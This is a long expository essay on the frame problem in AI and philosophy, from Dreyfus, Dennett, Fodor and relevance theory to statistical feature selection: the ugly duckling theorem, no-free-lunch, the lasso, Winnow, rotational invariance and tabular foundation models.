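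The regress is the weaker part of Dreyfus's case because it assumes that a machine must decide which rule to apply before it applies one. Chow points out that certain cues can trigger a procedure directly, without an earlier decision to use it. A betting program could start its routine whenever someone hands it a racing form. It would sometimes start at the wrong moment, but there would be no regress. The retrieval problem is harder to escape. A program that never looks at obituaries saves time, but it loses its bet on the day an obituary matters. Some of Dreyfus's evidence, however, is out of date. In 1972 he pointed out that no program had become chess champion or proved an interesting theorem, and programs have since done both.

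### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has stored this fact but has not inferred that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

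The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. It has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. The designers then give a third robot, R2D1, a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

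R1 fails because its plan ignores an indirect effect, which is an instance of the ramification problem. R1D1 would eventually find that effect, but it considers implications in no useful order. R2D1 can tell which implications matter, but only by working through them, so it saves no time. Dennett quotes Minsky on why a system of axioms is prone to this problem. Ordinary logic is monotonic, so axioms about relevance remove none of the unwanted theorems and only add statements that they are irrelevant.

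A logic program could pass this test. Suppose its designer has written that a battery survives an explosion only if the bomb is somewhere else, and that whatever is on the wagon goes where the wagon goes. Reasoning backward from the goal, the robot checks whether the bomb will be next to the battery after the pull, finds that both are on the wagon, and rejects the plan. This takes two steps and doesn't involve the colour of the walls. But the robot passes only because the designer listed what destroys batteries. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, changes the story so that it is −100°C outside the room, cold enough to freeze the bomb. Pulling the wagon out is then safe because of the temperature, which the robot had no reason to consider before. The designer can add a rule about temperature, but there will be other variations that the designer has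 not thought of.

Dennett also argued that better knowledge would not solve R1D1's problem. Suppose it knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the last figure matters, and nothing about the number itself shows that. Dennett therefore denied that the frame problem is the old problem of induction, which asks how past experience justifies expectations about the future. An agent could have all the right expectations and still fail to retrieve the one it needed in time. James Fetzer later argued that the frame problem is an instance of induction, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls highly controversial.

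People cope with such demands all the time. Dennett's example is making himself a turkey sandwich at midnight, with a beer. To do this, he must know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, but he does not consciously consider any of this. Yet he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned, so his behaviour depends on a great deal of information, and he cannot discover how by introspection.

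Minsky and Roger Schank proposed that people rely on stereotypes of common situations, which they called frames and scripts. A stereotype of a restaurant directs a person's attention to the menu and the bill, and supplies normal values for whatever the person doesn't examine. Dennett agreed that programs built on such stereotypes did well when events followed the stereotype, but they could not recover when events departed from it, and a designer had to add a provision for each new case by hand. He compared their behaviour to that of insects with rigid routines.

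### Any belief may bear on any other

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a general reason to expect difficulty in determining what is relevant. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he compared forming everyday beliefs to testing scientific theories, where anything might turn out to be relevant. Before Newton, few people would have guessed that the fall of an apple had any bearing on the orbit of the moon. Fodor called a process informationally unencapsulated if nobody can set a limit in advance on the information that may bear on it. Vision is mostly encapsulated. In a well-known illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and found them equal. Deciding what to believe is unencapsulated, because any belief can bear on any other, given suitable beliefs connecting them.

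A rough calculation shows why this looked hopeless for a computer. In Chow's football example, the result is relevant to the beer in the fridge only in combination with two other beliefs. A program with 1,000 beliefs would have about 166 million sets of three to test, which would take under three minutes at a million sets a second. With a million beliefs, testing every set of three at the same rate would take more than 5,000 years.

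Fodor concluded that computation, as cognitive scientists understood it, could not explain how people arrive at their beliefs. But the arithmetic does not show that a program has to search so crudely. The encyclopedia points out that a web search engine draws on billions of pages, on any subject, and finds those that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. A process can therefore have access to everything without being slow. However, the search engine starts from two words that someone typed, and Fodor's question is how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up.

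Several AI researchers thought the philosophers had changed the subject. When Fodor wrote in 1987 that the frame problem was "too important to leave it to the hackers", Patrick Hayes, who had coined the term with McCarthy, retorted that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) quotes both remarks. Drew McDermott's paper in the same 1987 volume as Fodor's is subtitled *Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem*. McCarthy, by contrast, welcomed philosophers' help in his 1985 notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, and wrote that understanding the mind requires thinking about actual mechanisms.

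Hayes and McDermott were right about what the name "frame problem" meant, and Dennett had already apologised for appropriating it. He argued in his defence that solving the narrow problem might move the difficulty elsewhere. The history of successor state axioms partly supports him. These axioms are short because whoever writes them has already worked out which actions can affect which fluents, and that is a judgement about relevance.

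### Getting by with less

If rationality requires considering everything relevant, people are not rational. Dennett observed that people plan how to move a piano upstairs, start, and then have to back down because of an obstacle they could have foreseen. McDermott made a similar point in defence of AI, arguing that a machine that sometimes overlooks things is no worse than the people who made it. Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality supports a less demanding standard. It holds that people have limited time and memory, so they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

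Other critics attacked Fodor's standard directly. Steven Pinker, in *So how does the mind work*, objects that Fodor credits individual minds with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Everyday reasoning did not connect apples with the moon, so a theory of common sense does not have to explain how it could have. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a University of Maryland thesis, holds that Fodor's argument rests on a norm of rationality that no one could satisfy. The thesis recommends an achievable norm instead.

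Fodor replied that a bound is not enough, because somebody still has to say where to draw it. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, turns this into a dilemma about mental shortcuts, such as ignoring whatever two options have in common. If a shortcut is appropriate only in some contexts, the reasoner must first recognise those contexts, and the original problem returns. If the shortcut applies everywhere, it reduces the information to consider, but there is no reason to expect that what it discards is irrelevant.

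Chow argues that rules of thumb keep the amount of information manageable but do not explain why that information is so often useful. Chow thinks people do not know everything that bears on their decisions and, outside science and philosophy, rarely try to find out. They get by because of how their memories organise what they know. Someone looking for a Sherlock Holmes story among several hundred books will find it quickly if the books are arranged by author, but no clever search method will help much if they are in random order. This explanation is plausible, but Chow only sketches how memory comes to be usefully arranged.

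Glymour asks for the relevant stuff "for the task", which suggests a more modest aim. The things a doctor should attend to may have nothing in common with the things a bettor should. If so, there may be good answers for many particular tasks but no general method that produces them. This would suit an engineer but not Fodor or Dreyfus, who wanted to know how one person moves between such tasks without being told which one has come up.

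The most developed reply is relevance theory. Sperber and Wilson describe a host who is choosing a dish for Granny. She likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specialises in osso bucco, and has complained about always getting kedgeree, so the host decides on osso bucco. The host doesn't recall her once saying that you can't find good veal any more, but the decision is still reasonable. Sperber and Wilson argue that people only ever use some of the relevant evidence they have, and that Fodor was therefore trying to explain an ability the mind doesn't have.

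Sperber and Wilson define the relevance of a piece of information by its costs and benefits. The benefit is its cognitive effect, meaning the beliefs it allows someone to form or revise. The cost is the effort of processing it. Relevance rises with effect and falls with effort. Suppose someone has bought a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000, and receives one of these messages:

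- You have won $500.
- You have won $10, $500 or $1,000.
- Exactly one of these two statements is true: the square root of 2207 is not 49; you have not won $500.

The message that names only $500 is more relevant than the one that lists all three prizes, because it has all the same effects and more, and takes no more effort to understand. The message about the square root is also less relevant than the plain one, because the winner has to do more work to reach the same belief. The winner must work out that 49 squared is 2401, so the square root of 2207 is not 49, and "you have not won $500" must therefore be false.

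The mind can't compare every possible combination of facts in this way, since doing so would take more effort than it was worth. Sperber and Wilson propose that it begins with whatever is easiest to notice and remember. This is sensible only if what comes easily tends to be useful, and they argue that evolution and learning have often made it so. People notice moving objects more readily than still ones, and seeing a snake reminds them of what they know about snakes. Several lines of thought compete for attention at any time. The mind puts more effort into a line that is producing more and more effect, and stops pursuing one that no longer produces any. To do this, it needs only to sense whether effect and effort are rising or falling, not to calculate them as numbers.

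This gives a principled answer to Fodor's question about when to stop. It works less well for Taylor's jockey, because the result depends on whether seeing Smith's name in the obituaries brings the race to mind. That depends on how memory links the two, and Sperber and Wilson say they have no theory of memory. They also accept that their procedure will cut off some promising lines of thought too soon, but they think human thinking does this too.

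### Fridgeons and grue

Fodor also challenged the law of inertia itself. People trust it because most things stay the same when something happens, but Fodor asked which things count. He defined a particle as a fridgeon at a given time if and only if his fridge is on at that time. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes an astronomical number of things.

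This causes no difficulty in logic, where a single definition is enough:

```
Fridgeon(x, s)  ↔  Particle(x) ∧ On(fridge, s)
```

A program that keeps track of whether the fridge is on can derive everything else about fridgeons when it needs to. But Fodor cast doubt on the justification for inertia, the law that most properties stay the same. Whether this law is true depends on which properties are listed, and the law does not specify the list.

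Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty about prediction in 1954. An object is grue if it is green and the time is before some future moment t, or if it is blue and the time is t or later. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two imply different colors for every emerald from t onward.

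The same trick works on a planner that relies on inertia. Suppose an emerald is lying in a drawer and nobody touches it.

| What the planner assumes will persist | Before t | From t onward |
|---|---|---|
| Being green | green, and therefore grue | still green |
| Being grue | grue, and therefore green | still grue, and therefore blue |

Both planners apply the law of inertia correctly, but only one predicts that the emerald will turn blue in the drawer. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but that doesn't disqualify the word, because "green" can be defined the same way. If "bleen" means blue before t and green from then on, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions. That describes our habits well enough, but it gives a newly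 built machine no basis for choosing words except those habits. In machine learning, the corresponding preference is part of a learner's inductive bias.

Gryz thinks that fridgeons add nothing to Dennett's problem. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property, and it changes even more often than whether the particle is a fridgeon. People ignore it because it is irrelevant to nearly everything they do. Choosing the right properties would then be one more case of choosing what is relevant. Sperber and Wilson explain that nobody bothers to infer that a particle is a fridgeon because nothing further follows from it. By contrast, if some food is refrigerated, it will keep longer and taste different, and each of these has further consequences.

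Sperber and Wilson's explanation rules out fridgeons but not grue. An emerald that is grue at t is blue, and we can infer as much from its being blue as from its being green, so inferential richness cannot distinguish grue from green. Sperber and Wilson also mention astrology as a rich but useless system of concepts. They fall back on evolution, which favours roughly true theories because these give an organism some control over its surroundings. This may explain why people have the concept "green", but a designer choosing fluents for a robot still has to rely on concepts that people already have.

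### Doing without the list of facts

Dreyfus responded that people never face the problem. He drew on Martin Heidegger, for whom a person is always already in some situation and sees things in terms of what they are for. The handicapper in *What Computers Can't Do* wants to pick a winner and has a sense of the effort winning takes. When he reads that Smith's mother has died, he immediately sees the news as a threat to Smith's chances, without retrieving a list of facts about Smith and testing each one. According to Dreyfus, the frame problem arises only for those who start with meaningless facts and try to give them significance afterwards.

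This is a convincing description of experience, but it doesn't explain what happens in the handicapper's head to make the news stand out. Dennett compared explanations that stop at this point to trying to learn how a magician saws a lady in half by watching carefully from the audience. Wheeler, who like Dreyfus draws on Heidegger, also calls the proposal incomplete until someone explains how a physical system could be in a situation in this sense. He does accept Dreyfus's argument that a machine could not achieve this by storing a description of every context. He gives the example of his own computer, which is connected with his office, his paper and his academic career, but also with computer games, with negotiations over how long his son may play them, and so with being a good parent. A written description of all these connections would soon have to cover most of a person's life.

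Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that store as little description of the world as possible. Simple behaviours run side by side, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. One steers away from obstacles, while another makes the robot wander. If someone moves a chair, the robot senses it in the new place and turns. The technical frame problem does not come up, because the robot has no database of sentences to update.

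Dreyfus admired Brooks's approach but wrote that such robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to "fixed isolable features of the environment" and not to changes in what those features mean (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, a robot that steers away from anything within half a metre will also steer away from the person it is supposed to hand a cup to. Brooks had chosen the relevant variables himself when he chose the sensors and wired them up.

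Wheeler responded by dividing the problem. He thinks that within a single context, special-purpose links between an organism and its surroundings can solve it. A female cricket, for example, finds a male by his song, and Barbara Webb has reproduced the mechanism in robots. A tube connects the cricket's ears, so sound reaches each eardrum from both outside and inside. At the pitch of the male's song, the two combine to produce a stronger vibration on the side nearer to him. At other pitches, the difference is a poor guide to direction. The shape of her body therefore does most of the selecting, so she doesn't have to listen to everything and then decide which sounds matter.

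The cricket's ears help only with finding a mate. Wheeler appeals to what he calls continuous reciprocal causation to explain how a system can move between an open-ended number of contexts. Each part of the system constantly affects many others and they affect it in turn, so no part has a fixed function and the whole can reorganise itself as circumstances change. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account, in which past experience leaves the brain with a repertoire of stable patterns of activity, and a new stimulus tips it into one of them. Both ideas explain how a system might change its responses without using rules. But Wheeler's objection to mental shortcuts applies here too, because a system can reorganise itself fluently in ways that have nothing to do with what is relevant.

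Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a less radical change. In their model, many specialist processes run in parallel, and each determines whether it has something to contribute. Their contributions then combine in a shared workspace. No central process has to examine every fact, the task that defeated R2D1. The quality of the result depends on how accurately the specialists determine their own relevance.

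### Neural networks in the 1990s

Some people hoped neural networks would make the dispute obsolete. A network stores its knowledge in the weights of its connections, not in a list of sentences it has to search. The weights act together on each input, so in a sense the network applies everything it has learned at once. Dennett had been sceptical of such hopes in 1984 and dismissed most claims for parallel processing as handwaving.

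In 1998 Haselager and van Rappard argued that the frame problem was just as serious for networks, because seeing the consequences of an event requires structured information. "The bomb is on the wagon" and "the wagon is on the bomb" contain the same words but lead to different plans, and a network that spreads each idea over many units has to distinguish them. Small networks could do this for small sets of sentences, but Haselager and van Rappard doubted that the methods would scale to anything like the amount a person knows. Wheeler adds that network researchers, like logicians, mostly worked on artificially restricted problems, in which the designer could list in advance every context and every factor that might matter.

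The point about scale was a forecast, and it has held up poorly. Language models are neural networks that handle structured text in quantities nobody had tried in 1998, although people still disagree about whether this refutes the philosophers' arguments. Wheeler's point was about how researchers set up their problems and does not depend on network size.

### Relevance realization and active inference

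Researchers in two recent lines of work look for the answer in what living things must do to stay alive. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues call their approach relevance realization, and they compare relevance to biological fitness. The traits that make a fish fit have little in common with those that make a cactus fit, so biologists can't list the traits that make organisms fit in general, but they do have a general theory of how fitness comes about. Vervaeke and his colleagues hope to explain in the same way how an organism arrives at what is relevant, without having to define relevance itself. They think the process works by balancing opposed tendencies, such as exploiting a known food source and exploring for a new one.

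In 2024 Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that cognition is not fundamentally computation. They argued that an organism must turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem before it can follow any rule, that even bacteria do this because they have to maintain themselves, and that no algorithm can fully capture the process. Their starting point is close to Dreyfus's, but the claim about algorithms is more doubtful. Biologists' detailed computer models of how a bacterium swims toward sugar reproduce its choice of direction quite well. Jaeger and his colleagues can answer that a simulated bacterium has nothing at stake, but that is a claim about what it is to be alive, and it gives no reason why a machine could not pick out the same facts.

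Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, does try to give a mathematical account. According to this theory, an organism has an internal model that predicts what it will sense, and it both revises the model and acts on the world so as to keep prediction errors small. Errors don't all count equally. In the simplest case each one contributes to the total in proportion to

precision × (observed value − predicted value)²

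where precision is the model's estimate of how reliable that signal is. An error of 3 contributes 36 if the precision is 4, and only 0.09 if it is 0.01. Paying attention to something amounts to giving it a high precision. This suggests an explanation of relevance, in which an organism ignores most of what it senses because its model assigns most signals a precision close to zero.

*What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines a recent account of this type and earlier attempts, and finds them all inadequate as explanations. It also says that every other framework in cognitive science has failed. One difficulty with the formula is that the right precision for a signal depends on the context. News about a jockey's family should get almost no precision on an ordinary day and a great deal on the day of the race, so the model has to recognise the context before it can set the precision,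 which raises Dreyfus's question again. The formula also applies only to quantities that the model already predicts. If the handicapper's model has no variable for how the jockey is feeling, it has no precision to raise when his mother dies.

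## Choosing among listed variables: statistical learning from 1969

Suppose the racing form did include the news about the jockey's family, along with a thousand other facts that Dreyfus's machine might have collected. Each past race becomes a row in a table and each fact a column, and a learning program must use past results to find which columns help predict the next race. Statisticians call this variable selection, and machine-learning researchers call it feature selection. It is an easier version of the relevance problem because a person has already chosen the task and listed the candidate variables. In this version, researchers can prove how much evidence a program needs to pick a few useful columns out of many useless ones.

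### Why a learner needs assumptions

One way to predict a race is to look up similar races. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved a result that makes this harder than it sounds. He named it the ugly duckling theorem, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another. Here are three birds, two recorded properties, and a third property defined from those two:

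| | White | Large | White if and only if large |
|---|---|---|---|
| First swan | yes | yes | yes |
| Second swan | yes | no | no |
| Duckling | no | no | yes |

The swans agree on one of the two recorded properties, and the first swan and the duckling agree on neither, but the last column groups the first swan with the duckling. With "and", "or" and "not", one can define sixteen properties from two yes/no columns, including one that everything has and one that nothing has. Any two of these birds share exactly four of the sixteen, and each has four that the other lacks. In general, as Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, if the recorded properties distinguish n basic kinds of thing (four here), there are 2ⁿ definable properties, and any two things of different kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

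The ugly duckling theorem applies when every definable property counts equally, so it does not make resemblance meaningless. Blumson concludes that some properties must count more than others, and shows that shortening the list of properties is not always enough. If only the most specific descriptions count, such as "white and large", then birds of different kinds share none, and all pairs are equally unlike. A program that predicts from similar cases therefore needs weights for its variables, and these weights do not follow from logic. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe later proved a single theorem that covers both the duckling and Goodman's grue emerald.

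In a related argument from 1980, Tom Mitchell, then at Rutgers University, showed that a learner must have a bias, by which he meant any ground for preferring one rule to another apart from whether they fit the training examples. Three yes/no columns allow eight rows, and so 2⁸ = 256 rules for assigning yes or no to them. If a program has the right answers for six of the rows and keeps every rule that fits, four rules remain. For each of the two unseen rows, two of these rules give yes and two give no, so the program has no basis for a prediction. It needs some further preference, for example for rules that use only one column. Mitchell's argument does not establish which bias a learner should have.

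Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this into a comparison between learning methods. He measured error only on cases outside the training data and counted each prediction as either right or wrong. Loosely stated, his no-free-lunch result is that for any two methods A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many target rules as B does. The two unseen rows above have four possible pairs of answers. Whatever a method predicts, it gets both right for one pair, both wrong for another, and one right for the other two. The result holds even when A is cross-validation, which chooses the method that does best on held-back data, and B is "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that does worst.

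The result depends on how one measures error. An earlier report, Wolpert (1995), notes that some methods have an advantage under squared error. For instance, if the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always guessing one half gives an average squared error of 0.25, while guessing 0 or 1 gives 0.5.

The more important limit is that the comparison gives every possible rule the same weight, and nearly all possible rules have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that data drawn evenly from all possibilities almost never have a description much shorter than the data themselves. Real datasets, however, compress well, and neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. The theorem therefore shows that a method's success comes from a match between its bias and the world, not that all methods are equally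 good in practice.

The assumption that only a few columns matter is a strong bias of this kind. Ten yes/no columns allow 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits, but at most 30,720 of those rules depend on three columns or fewer.

### What makes a column relevant

It seems natural to call a column relevant if its value changes the odds of the answer. This definition fails for a staircase light with a switch at each end:

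| Lower switch | Upper switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
| up | up | off |

If all four rows are equally common, the light is on half the time when the lower switch is up and half the time when it is down. The same is true of the upper switch. Neither switch alone helps predict the light, but the two together determine whether it is on. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or". A program that screens columns one at a time would discard both switches before it began to learn. It could test pairs instead, but 1,000 columns make 499,500 pairs. Some rules need three columns before any of them helps, and there are far more sets of three to test.

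*Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) tests several definitions of relevance on a larger version of this example. In terms of the staircase, its table has five columns: lower switch up, upper switch up, upper switch down, front door open, and front door shut. The one-at-a-time definition classes all five as irrelevant. A definition that counts a column as relevant only if removing it makes the answer harder to predict selects only the lower switch, because the table records the upper switch twice and either column can replace the other.

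Kohavi and John concluded that relevance comes in two degrees. Let Y be the answer, X a column, and S all the other columns.

- X is strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur, P(Y | X, S) differs from P(Y | S). The best possible predictor then gets worse if it loses X alone.
- X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but for some smaller set S′ of the other columns, P(Y | X, S′) differs from P(Y | S′).
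- Otherwise X is irrelevant.

P(Y | X, S) is the probability of each answer given the values of X and S. The lower switch is strongly relevant, the two records of the upper switch are weakly relevant, and the two door columns are irrelevant.

Even a strongly relevant column may be of no use to a particular learner. In another of Kohavi and John's examples, the answer is yes if C is true or if A and B are both true, and all eight combinations are equally common. All three columns are strongly relevant. But if the learner can only use rules of the form "yes when these columns have these values", the best rule uses C alone. That rule is right in seven of the eight cases, and adding a condition on A or B makes it less accurate.

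For this reason, Kohavi and John recommend choosing columns with the learner that will use them. Their wrapper method runs the learner on different subsets of columns, measures its accuracy on held-back data, and keeps the subset that does best. The alternative, a filter, selects columns before the learner runs. One filter, FOCUS, looks for the smallest set of columns that determines every answer in the training data. Given medical records, it would select the patients' social security numbers, since each number occurs once and so determines the diagnosis, but the resulting rule would be useless for new patients.

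Leaving irrelevant columns in the data can make a model much less accurate. Kohavi and John ran C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on a standard benchmark problem with three relevant columns and three irrelevant ones. Five of the tree's fifteen tests used irrelevant columns, and its error rate was 24.3%. With only the relevant columns, the error rate was 11.1%.

### How the lasso reaches exactly zero

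Trying every subset is feasible only for short lists. Twenty columns have about a million subsets, and 1,000 columns have more than 10³⁰⁰. The lasso avoids this search by selecting columns while it fits the weights. It caps the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for any fixed penalty per unit of that sum, some cap produces the same result.

The calculation is simplest when the columns have the same scale and are uncorrelated, because each weight is then a separate problem. Let c be the weight that would fit the data best without a penalty, and let λ be the price. The lasso chooses the weight w that minimises

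½(w − c)² + λ|w|

and the solution is

```
w = c − λ    if c is greater than λ
w = 0        if c is between −λ and λ
w = c + λ    if c is less than −λ
```

When c is positive, raising w from 0 to a tiny amount δ improves the fit by about cδ and increases the penalty by λδ. If c is smaller than λ, even this first step increases the penalty by more than it improves the fit, so the weight stays at exactly zero. This is why zero is so common. Ridge regression uses the penalty ½λw² instead. For a tiny δ, this penalty is far smaller than the improvement of cδ, so the weight always moves away from zero, and the solution is w = c/(1 + λ).

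| Best weight without a penalty | Lasso, λ = 0.5 | Ridge, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The lasso also shrinks the weight that should stay at 2. Someone has to choose λ, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

The lasso does not always select the columns that matter. Suppose a table records the temperature in two identical columns. The penalty is the same however the lasso divides the weight between them, so a zero weight on one doesn't show whether it is relevant. *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* lists highly correlated columns as a case where the lasso may do poorly, along with tables that have far more columns than rows. The lasso also fails on the staircase light. The best weighted sum of the two switches is a constant, so both weights go to zero even though both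 switches control the light. If a person adds a column called "both", which is 1 when both switches are up and 0 otherwise, then lower + upper − 2 × both fits the light exactly.

### Winnow

Suppose a depot records 1,000 yes/no facts about every parcel, and a parcel needs special handling if it is fragile, perishable or alive. A program predicts whether each parcel in turn needs special handling, then receives the right answer. It isn't told which three facts matter. How many mistakes will it make before it learns the rule?

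Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988) begins with a method that ignores how much computation it needs. The program keeps a list of every rule that might be right and predicts whatever most of them imply. Each mistake eliminates at least half the list, so a list of N rules allows at most log₂ N mistakes. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three columns out of 1,000, and 256 rules for each choice, which makes about 43 billion rules but at most 35 mistakes. With a million columns, the limit is 65 mistakes. So very little evidence is enough to find three relevant columns in a million, even if they combine like the light switches, but the program would have to keep about 43 quintillion rules.

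Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, needs only one number per column. It works for rules like the depot's, where the answer is yes if at least one of k relevant facts is true. For n columns, the procedure is:

1. Give every column a weight of 1.
2. For each parcel, add up the weights of the facts that are true of it. Predict yes if the total is above n/2, and no otherwise.
3. If the prediction was no and the answer is yes, double the weights of the facts that are true of this parcel.
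4. If the prediction was yes and the answer is no, set those weights to zero.
5. If the prediction was right, change nothing.

Winnow never sets a relevant weight to zero, because step 4 applies only when the answer is no, and then no relevant fact is true. Each time step 3 applies, at least one relevant fact is true, so its weight doubles. A weight doubles only while it is at most n/2, so it never exceeds n and can double at most log₂ n times. With k relevant weights, step 3 therefore applies at most k log₂ n times.

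Step 4 can't happen much more often. All the weights together start at n. Step 3 adds at most n/2 to this sum, step 4 removes at least n/2, and the sum can't fall below zero. So step 4 happens at most two more times than step 3. In total, Winnow makes at most

2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes.

Littlestone also proved a lower limit: if an adversary picks the examples, any method can be forced into at least k⌊log₂(n/k)⌋ mistakes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For three relevant columns, the figures are:

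| Columns | Winnow's mistakes, at most | Mistakes an adversary can force on any method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 121 | 54 |

Adding 999,000 irrelevant columns causes Winnow to make at most 60 more mistakes, because it multiplies its weights. Nineteen doublings take a weight from 1 to more than half a million. The perceptron, an older method, adds to its weights instead, and Littlestone cites experiments in which its mistakes rose in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

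Winnow can also learn the staircase light if it is also given combinations of columns as candidates. The light is on when either of two combinations is true: "lower up and upper down" or "lower down and upper up". With 1,000 original columns, there are 2,000,001 combinations of at most two conditions. The formula then gives a bound of 85 mistakes, but the program has to store two million weights.

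These guarantees assume the answers contain no errors. If someone marks a fragile parcel as ordinary and Winnow predicted yes, the weight for "fragile" goes to zero, and doubling can't raise it again. Littlestone's second version divides the weights instead of setting them to zero, which makes it more robust to such errors.

### Learners indifferent to rotation

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, compared the lasso and ridge penalties in logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability of yes. With the lasso penalty, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant columns, while with the ridge penalty it can grow in direct proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

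Ng traced the difference to rotational invariance. Suppose a table gives positions on a map as distances east and north. Turning the map by 45 degrees changes the columns to distances north-east and north-west. A learner is rotationally invariant if turning all its inputs in the same way, in training and in use, never changes its predictions. This is reasonable for maps. But in a table of patients' ages and shoe sizes, a rotation replaces the columns with two mixtures of age and shoe size, and a rotationally invariant learner does equally well with either table. If the answer depends on age alone, the learner has to pick out age from all the possible mixtures.

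Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant learner, there is a problem in which the answer is yes exactly when one column exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs a number of examples proportional to n/ε, where n is the number of columns and ε is the acceptable error rate. Going from a thousand columns to a million multiplies n by a thousand but only doubles log n.

Besides ridge regression, the invariant learners include the perceptron, most support vector machines, and ordinary multilayer neural networks whose starting weights favour no direction. Winnow, the lasso, and decision trees that split on one column at a time are not invariant. In Ng's experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant column, the lasso version still had a very low error rate with 1,000 columns, while the ridge version's error rate rapidly approached that of coin-flipping.

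This is a worst-case result, so invariant learners may still do well on some problems. The preference for single columns is itself a bias that suits tables in which each column means something, but it suits photographs poorly because hardly any single pixel matters.

### Tables since 2022

Ng's contrast was still visible in practice in 2022, when Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux used 45 datasets to compare neural networks with methods that combine many decision trees. The trees did better on medium-sized tables, and uninformative columns hurt them less than they hurt simple networks. When the researchers rotated the data, the trees no longer did better.

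Newer networks have largely caught up. A tabular foundation model is a network that trains once, on a great many tables, and then works on new tables without further training. It takes in a labelled table and some new rows, and predicts the labels for those rows. TabPFN, a prominent example, trains on millions of synthetic tables. Some columns in these tables are irrelevant, so the network can learn how to deal with irrelevant columns in general.

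Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on synthetic tables with 1,500 rows and two informative columns. They added random columns to raise the total from 4 to 512, and accuracy stayed high and stable. Attention, which is how such a network weights some parts of its input above others, spread across many columns in the middle layers and concentrated on the two informative ones by the last layer. Those two always received the most attention. The test was fairly easy, since even with 512 columns it had far more rows per column than Ng's 100 rows for 1,000 columns.

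Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, also used real data. They added shuffled copies of the existing columns to 42 tables. These copies keep their values but lose any connection with the answer. With seven shuffled columns for every original one, the share of variation explained fell by a median of 0.0014 for TabPFN v2 and 0.0713 for TabDPT, another foundation model. TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, like TabPFN v2, stayed close to their original accuracy.

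The two models differ in how they take in a table. TabDPT combines each row into a single unit before processing it, while TabPFN v2 keeps a separate unit for each cell and compares cells along both rows and columns. They also trained on different data, so Zhao and colleagues built a small model of each type and trained both on the same artificial tasks. In these tasks the best possible prediction has a known formula. It is a weighted sum in which

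weight on column j = λ × qⱼ × cⱼ

Here cⱼ measures how closely column j tracks the answer in the table, qⱼ is the probability that column j matters given the whole table, and λ shrinks all the weights equally.

For example, suppose a table has 50 rows and ten columns, only one of which matters, and the same noise level as the experiment. The first column has c = 0.8, and each of the others has c = 0.2 by chance. By the formula, q is 0.985 for the first column and less than 0.002 for each of the others. The resulting weights are 0.75 for the first column and 0.0003 for each of the others. If all ten columns matter instead, every q is 1, and the same data give weights of 0.55 and 0.14. The best predictor therefore has to judge from the data which columns to suppress, but only when some of them are irrelevant.

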